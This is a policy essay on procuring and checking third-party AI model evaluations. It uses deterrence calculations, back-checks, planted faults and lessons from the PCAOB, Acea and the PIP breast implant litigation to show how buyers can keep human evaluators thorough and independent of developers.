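A legislature that requires more audits than evaluators can do will get late audits, shallow ones or exemptions. The EU's voluntary code of practice already contains such an exemption. Developers that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but are excused if they search early enough and can't find anyone qualified. The exemption is understandable, since a developer shouldn't be in breach because of a shortage, but it means that a reluctant developer benefits from the shortage.

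The law can set a schedule for audits in advance rather than wait until there are enough evaluators, because nobody will train them without some prospect of work. For example, it could require limited audits of the largest developers in 2028, moderate ones from 2030, and audits of smaller developers after that. It could also give each developer its own month for the audit, which would halve the number of people needed for moderate audits in the example above. The buyer could sign contracts a year before the first audits are due, so that evaluators can hire.

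A schedule should leave some time free. New models arrive without much notice, and an evaluator that has promised all its hours to annual audits can't test them. The buyer could pay a few specialists to keep, say, 15% of their time available, though this will look wasteful in a year with few new models.

If there still aren't enough evaluators, the buyer should openly drop some tests rather than ask for all of them at half the depth. A thin AI evaluation that reports "no danger found" doesn't show readers that the testing was too shallow to support a conclusion, whereas England's disclaimers at least made clear that the auditor had reached no opinion.

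### When a direct award is defensible

With so few suppliers, a buyer will sometimes want to award a contract without competition. This can be reasonable when only one evaluator has the necessary laboratory or security clearance, or when an unexpected model needs testing within days. A contract can also be too small to justify a tender. If three bidders each spend £8,000 competing for a £63,500 contract, together they spend the equivalent of 38% of its value.

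That is about the size of the contract that SaferAI won in October 2025 to review how AISI assesses risk. DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2025) records one tender and a price of £63,542.92, well below the level at which UK ministries normally have to hold a full competition. The stated reason for not holding one is "absence of competition for technical reasons", and the explanation field repeats the phrase almost word for word. The notice lists weights of 100 for technical quality and 100 for price. DSIT published it on the day the contract was signed, too late for another evaluator to object.

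None of this suggests that SaferAI did poor work or got the contract improperly. But AISI belongs to DSIT, so the department chose and paid the reviewer of its own institute. This is the auditee-pays model with a government as the auditee, and a direct award removes the last outside influence on the choice. A direct award is harder to defend here than when DSIT buys tests of someone else's model. Parliament or the National Audit Office could have picked the reviewer instead, even without a tender.

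DSIT handled a larger direct award better. It wanted Mila, the Canadian institute that had already helped to produce two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, to organise the next one. *International Resource* (2025), a notice DSIT published on 23 April, explained what the work required and why DSIT planned to use Mila. DSIT published the notice of the £720,000 award on 19 May, so anyone who disagreed had almost four weeks to object.

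A buyer should follow the second example whenever time allows, and publish these things before it signs:

- the evaluator's name, the price and the length of the contract
- what the work requires that other evaluators lack, and which others the buyer considered
- the evaluator's ties to the developer and to the buyer
- how long rivals have to object, and to whom

The reason should be specific enough for a rival to prove it wrong. If the buyer writes that "no other evaluator has a laboratory licensed for this work", a rival can disprove it by showing its own licence, but "technical reasons" is too vague to disprove. In an emergency, the buyer can publish the same details a few days after signing and redact whatever would endanger security. An emergency contract should also cover only the urgent test, with a fixed end date and no automatic renewal, so that the evaluator has to compete for the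 next contract.

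## Checking the evaluator's work after the award

An evaluator that has won a contract can save money by doing less than it promised. Many would do thorough work even if nobody checked, because they care about the result. But the buyer can't be sure which ones would, so it needs checks that make careless work unprofitable for all evaluators.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an evaluator can save s by cutting corners. The buyer repeats part of the work (a back-check) with probability r, the back-check reveals the fault with probability d, and an evaluator that gets caught loses L. Cutting corners doesn't pay if

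r × d × L ≥ s

If the evaluator can save €200,000, the buyer checks one contract in five, and a check reveals the fault half the time, then L must be at least 200,000 / (0.2 × 0.5) = €2 million. A small nonprofit would go bankrupt before paying that much, so raising the fine in the contract beyond what it can pay wouldn't deter it any further.

The buyer can instead reduce the loss it needs to threaten. The table uses the same invented figures.

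| What the buyer changes | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €2,000,000 |
| Uses a better check that reveals the fault 90% of the time | €1,111,000 |
| Reimburses computing costs, so that cutting corners saves only €50,000 | €500,000 |
| Checks every contract | €400,000 |
| Checks every contract with the better check | €222,000 |

Checking more contracts works, but it is expensive. If a back-check costs €80,000 and the buyer awards ten contracts a year, checking all ten instead of two adds €640,000 a year. Reimbursing computing costs is probably the cheapest change, since the buyer pays for computing either way.

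The buyer can also withhold part of the fee until the back-check period ends. Withholding a third of a €600,000 fee, or €200,000, would on its own deter poor work only if the buyer checked every contract and found every fault. Withholding more would leave a small evaluator unable to pay its staff. A buyer that disliked the report might also invent a fault to keep the money, so an independent party should hold it and decide whether the evaluator receives it.

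Losing future work can cost an evaluator more than losing the withheld payment. If it expects ten more contracts with a profit of €60,000 each, it has €600,000 to lose. Adding the withheld €200,000 brings L to €800,000, and the buyer can then deter the evaluator by checking half its contracts with a test that works half the time. The threat of losing future work fails with an evaluator that is about to close, or one whose other clients like lenient work.

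Insurance is better at compensating victims than at deterring carelessness. If an insurer pays the €2 million, the evaluator loses money only if it has to cover the first part of each claim or its premium rises after a bad check.

### Repeating part of an evaluation

In Gujarat, a back-check was a second reading at the same plant. An AI back-check needs preparation before the contract begins, because the developer may have changed the model by the time anyone wants to repeat a test.

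**Preserving the model.** The developer should keep the tested version for, say, six months, along with its standing instructions, filters, tools and settings. It should also record a digital fingerprint of the files so a second team can confirm it has the same model. The agreement with the developer must explicitly give the second team access to the model. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school with experts in AI governance that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying.

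**Rerunning a sample.** The second team repeats some of the original attempts with the same prompts and software. This catches invented results and scoring mistakes, but it takes a lot of attempts because models don't answer the same way every time. Suppose the evaluator reported success in 60 of 200 attempts, or 30%. If the second team makes 50 attempts, its success rate has to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 200 attempts, 9 points are enough. (The real margins are wider if many attempts use the same task.)

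To detect a low-effort search, the buyer needs a second team to look for the same danger with its own methods, the same access and a similar budget, without knowing what the first team concluded. Rerunning the original evaluation isn't enough, because the same weak prompts will produce the same weak result. A second evaluation can cost as much as the first, so the buyer might commission one for only one type of risk. The second team shouldn't see the first team's private test tasks unless it needs them, since every extra reader makes a leak to developers more likely.

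**Planted faults.** A buyer can hide known problems in the real job, as well as in a trial before the award. For example, it could hide ten transcripts of a model behaving dangerously among the 2,000 that the evaluator has promised to read. An evaluator that reads everything and recognises nine in ten will find at least seven of them 99% of the time. An evaluator that skips most of the transcripts, and so has only a 20% chance of finding each one, will find at least seven less than 0.1% of the time. To plant transcripts, the buyer needs them to pass through its computers before they reach the evaluator. Planting a fault in the model also tests whether the evaluator can find problems by probing the model, as well as recognise them in transcripts, but the developer must help and must keep the faulty version away from customers.

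The buyer should choose which contracts to check at random, after the reports are in. Large audit firms inspect their own teams' work, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* (Aobdia and Petacchi) found that teams could often predict which audits would be inspected and concentrated their effort on those. Teams returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder on later audits of the same client after a bad one.

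### Honest misses and careless ones

If a back-check finds a danger that the evaluator missed, the evaluator may have been careless or unlucky. Suppose 90 evaluators in 100 are thorough and miss a certain danger 10% of the time, while the other ten are careless and miss it 80% of the time. If all 100 test a dangerous model, nine thorough evaluators and eight careless ones will miss the danger. A buyer that punished everyone who missed it would punish more thorough evaluators than careless ones.

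The second team also has advantages. It may have newer software or know a trick published after the first test ended. Even a blind team can have a better idea.

Buyers should therefore judge how the evaluator worked, not just what it missed. They can check whether it followed the stopping rule, used its token budget, read the transcripts and investigated odd results. An evaluator that did all this using methods reasonable at the time should keep its fee. This standard protects honest evaluators, but it also lowers d, because a clever evaluator can keep good records while searching with little imagination.

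Repeated misses are stronger evidence of carelessness than a single miss. If the same 100 evaluators test two unrelated dangerous models, about 0.9 thorough evaluators and 6.4 quick ones will miss both dangers, so an evaluator that misses both has an 88% chance of being one of the quick ones. But a buyer with only a few contracts a year may wait a long time for a second miss unless it plants faults.

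### What inspections did for financial audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. It inspects an audit firm every year if the firm has more than 100 such clients, and every three years otherwise. It can punish both firms and individual auditors.

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a US-listed company, so researchers have trouble finding uninspected auditors for comparison. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found some in countries whose governments didn't let the PCAOB inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managed earnings. The two groups of auditors didn't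 differ noticeably before inspections began. The effect also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

The benefits of inspection seem to extend to audits that the PCAOB can't inspect. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' non-US-listed clients in 55 countries. Audits of these clients improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection.

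*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compared internal control audits by US auditors that received harsher and milder inspection reports. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep errors out of its accounts. After a harsher report, auditors found fault with more clients' controls. In DeFond and Lennox's 2015 working paper, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for an auditor with few inspection failures and 5.2% for one with many.

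The extra adverse opinions went to clients that had also misstated their accounts, so the auditors weren't simply criticising everyone more. Audit fees rose too, which suggests that the auditors were doing more work, although the rise was clear only for the firms inspected every year. The inspectors looked at whether an auditor had gathered and weighed enough evidence, and never criticised one for failing to issue an adverse opinion. An auditor therefore couldn't satisfy them just by issuing more adverse opinions. Inspectors of AI evaluators should copy this approach.

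These studies use indirect measures of quality, but together they are good evidence that inspections improve audits. They don't show that publishing inspection results is enough. DeFond and Lennox cite a 2010 study by Lennox and Pittman, which found that US auditors didn't lose significant market share after bad inspection reports. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. An AI inspector will probably need the power to punish evaluators, because developers may not drop an evaluator for being too easy on them.

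The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has recently appointed a retired EY auditor, Demetrios Logothetis, as its chair and replaced other board members, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The PCAOB's budget for 2026 was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, according to its *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear. That would be about an eighth less than in 2025.

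PCAOB inspectors will focus more on audit firms' own quality control systems, according to the board's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. But Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate those systems. In August 2026, the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

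Financial audits don't seem to be getting worse so far. In October 2026, the PCAOB's staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms inspected in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). In future years, it will be hard to tell from inspection results whether audits have improved or inspections have become milder. Umesh also reports that the PCAOB's enforcement will target misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That would be a bad rule for AI evaluators, because a danger they miss may cause no damage for years and then cause a great deal.

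### Scoring past performance

A buyer can also use the results of its checks when it awards the next contract. Acea, the utility that supplies Rome with electricity and water, began to do this in 2007 after deadly accidents involving the firms that maintain its power grid. Its engineers inspected worksites against a list of 136 items, such as materials and safety equipment. Acea then told the firms that it would base 75% of the score in future auctions on price and 25% on past inspection results.

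Andreyanov and colleagues, whose study began as a 2016 working paper by Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, found that the firms' compliance rose from 25% to over 80% before any auction had used the new scores. Power cuts became rarer and shorter relative to those at comparable utilities, while Acea's water service, which wasn't part of the scheme, stayed the same. The researchers value the safety improvements at €3.5–5.3 million a year and the reduction in power cuts at €6.6 million.

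The firms responded to the prospect of losing future work, which is encouraging for the deterrence calculation. But Acea's engineers inspected many worksites and could see whether each one was safe. A buyer of AI evaluations may have only three results a year for each evaluator, so it should average them over several years and share them with other public buyers.

Acea's firms also improved most on the items that carried the most weight in the score. Evaluators would do the same, so if a buyer gave points for punctual, well-formatted reports, they would concentrate on punctuality and formatting. The buyer should give points mainly for finding planted faults and for results that hold up in back-checks. The score should never depend on whether the developer was satisfied.

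Past-performance scores could keep out newcomers, who have no record. *Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a laboratory market and found that some scoring systems discouraged entry, but that careful design could avoid the problem. A buyer might give a newcomer the average score of existing evaluators until it has finished two contracts. The score should also follow the people who led the work, because otherwise a careless team could close its organisation and get an average score under a new name.

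Acea eventually dropped the scoring because bidders strongly opposed it. In AI evaluation, a handful of suppliers could threaten to stop bidding, so the buyer should agree on the scoring rules with them before a bad score gives any of them a reason to object.

### What liability did in the breast implant case

Customers or injured people might sue an evaluator for careless work, which would add to L. Such lawsuits can be slow, as the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows. For years, PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. Around 300,000 women received its implants. PIP had hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system under EU law.

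TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland didn't examine the company's purchase records or have the implants tested. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010.

PIP was bankrupt, so victims sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 and argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

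A court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay compensation in 2013. An appeal court reversed the order in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The risk of being sued didn't make TÜV Rheinland inspect thoroughly, though lawsuits did eventually bring some victims compensation. The company could comply with the rules, as the EU court read them, and still miss the fraud. New rules probably did more to change inspections. An EU regulation adopted in 2017 requires certifiers to visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years.

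A contract that specifies transcript reviews, surprise requests for records and a stopping rule would make an AI evaluator's carelessness easier to prove. But most evaluators have far less money than a large testing company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems if the possible damages were out of proportion to their fees. They also worry that developers might sue over honest reports that hurt the developers' share price. They suggest protecting auditors that follow established good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

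A workable compromise would be to make evaluators liable only for gross negligence, up to a few times their fee, and leave the developer liable for the rest. An evaluator that fabricated results should get no protection.

### A second auditor against collusion

A developer might pay its evaluator to hide a problem. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) studies an organisation that can check on a manager with two auditors, a cheap one who may collude with the manager and an expensive one who is honest. The organisation can use the expensive auditor only occasionally, because even occasional checks make it risky for the cheap auditor and the manager to collude.

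A simplified calculation shows how often the honest auditor has to come. Suppose a developer and its evaluator would together gain G from a false report, and would lose that gain and pay fines of F if a second auditor exposed them. If the second auditor comes with probability q and always discovers the deal, colluding doesn't pay when

q × F ≥ (1 − q) × G

If G is €10 million and F is €40 million, a 20% chance of a visit is enough. If F is only €3 million, about the size of the largest penalty in the Illinois act, the chance has to be 77%.

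Fines on the developer and the evaluator both help deter collusion, because each would demand a share of the gain that covers its own risk. A law can therefore deter collusion by fining a rich developer even when the evaluator is too poor to pay a large fine. Fining the developer can't deter the evaluator's ordinary laziness, however, if the developer doesn't know about it.

The second auditor must be someone the developer can't also win over. That is hard to guarantee when the few evaluators in the field check one another's work, since one may go easy on another in the hope of getting the same treatment later. A government institute that doesn't sell evaluations would be a safer choice, as would a foreign team chosen at the last moment.

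### Paying evaluators to stay alert

Government could instead change what it pays evaluators for. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, whose job is much like that of evaluators in an audit scheme. A thorough regulator spends more but detects unsafe conduct more often than a lax one. Companies see how thorough their regulator is and then decide whether to act safely.

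The model compares two kinds of government payment. With a bounty, the regulator gets paid only when it catches an unsafe company. With a vigilant incentive, it gets paid every time, but loses the payment if the government discovers that it missed unsafe conduct. The table shows a regulator's profit when thoroughness costs 1 unit, the payment is 1.2, and thorough regulators detect unsafe conduct 60% of the time while lax ones never do.

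| The company is | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. A thorough regulator deters the company from being unsafe, so it catches nothing and earns no bounty. Regulators therefore stop being thorough, and the company becomes unsafe again. The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterring the company only if they are thorough.

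The vigilant incentive also has a weakness. When companies are always safe (top row), a lax regulator earns more than a thorough one, so regulators may become complacent until unsafe conduct returns. A larger payment would keep more regulators thorough even when companies are unsafe, but Bova and colleagues warn that it could slow companies whose work carries little risk.

The model doesn't include false alarms. A lax regulator could call every company unsafe, miss nothing, and keep its 1.2 without doing any work. False alarms would delay harmless AI models, and eventually nobody would believe real alarms. The government would have to take money back for false alarms too, so someone would have to establish which alarms were false.

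It would also have to discover the misses, and these may be too rare for penalties to deter quick work. In the earlier example with one dangerous model in ten, a thorough evaluator misses a danger on 1% of all models and a quick one on 8%. If thorough work costs €300,000 more per model, the penalty for a miss would have to be at least €300,000 / 0.07, or about €4.3 million, to make thorough work worthwhile for the evaluator, even if every miss were discovered.

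Planted faults make the sums much smaller. If the buyer plants five, a thorough evaluator will find 4.5 of them on average, and a quick evaluator will find only one. A deduction of €86,000 for each missed fault then makes thoroughness worthwhile, and an evaluator that missed all five would lose €430,000 of a €600,000 fee. As in the trial before the award, the buyer should include some clean models and deduct money for false alarms about them.

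### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body to do this checking for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit, and the government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine or expel those who do poor work. It could inspect an audit by having another auditor repeat it with equivalent access.

To keep companies and governments from capturing the body, Brundage and colleagues want varied funding, many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments with the power to appoint and remove them. It would pay more than government salaries. Until it exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, including how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. (Companies funding reports on their own auditors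 would create an obvious conflict of interest.)

Evidence from financial auditing supports having a separate body check evaluators' work. It also suggests that this body needs a legal right to test the developer's model, since auditors in countries that kept the PCAOB out did worse work. If the body could read only the evaluator's files, it could check the paperwork but not whether a better search would have found something.

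The body could be small. If ten audits a year cost $1 million each, repeating a fifth of the work would cost about $2 million, plus the body's own staff. Hiring inspectors would be harder than raising the money, because twenty of them would be a noticeable share of a field with a few hundred specialists, and most would probably come from the evaluators they inspect.

The recent changes at the PCAOB show the risk of political control. A government that replaces a board's members can change how the board inspects auditors within about a year, for better or worse. This would be harder if several governments shared the appointments, but they could also block each other, and a US legislature may not want to give foreign governments a say. Publishing every inspection result, with names, would at least help outsiders notice if standards slipped.

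A full regulator seems premature while there are so few audits to inspect. A government institute could start by rechecking a random fifth of them and publishing the results. Legislators would then know how bad the problem is before they design a larger body.

### Warning signs to track

A buyer can keep records on its own evaluators without a new institution. In its 2025 memo on buying AI, the White House told US agencies to write quality-assurance surveillance plans with measurable outcomes, according to Ho and colleagues. The memo applies to AI systems, but a buyer of evaluations could write a similar plan to watch for these signs.

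| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The evaluator stopped while scores were still rising | The developer ended its access early |
| Junior staff replaced the named experts soon after the award | Another company hired the experts away |
| Results often fall just below a danger threshold | The developer holds back models that exceed it |
| Logs arrive late or leave out failed runs | A software fault lost them |
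| Staff hours are too short for the transcripts they claim to have read | AI sorted the transcripts first |
| Conclusions get softer after the developer sees a draft | The draft contained factual errors |
| The evaluator finds fewer problems for developers that chose it | Those developers are more careful |
| Users soon find an ability that the report said was absent | They had newer tools |
| The developer offers the evaluator other work or hires its staff | The field has few qualified people |

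Any one of these signs is a good reason for a back-check outside the lottery, though it doesn't prove the work was bad. The buyer should record these checks separately from the random ones. The PCAOB doesn't choose the audits it inspects at random, so its failure rates may not represent auditors' work in general. If a buyer mixed suspicious cases with random ones, it would no longer know how good its evaluators usually are.
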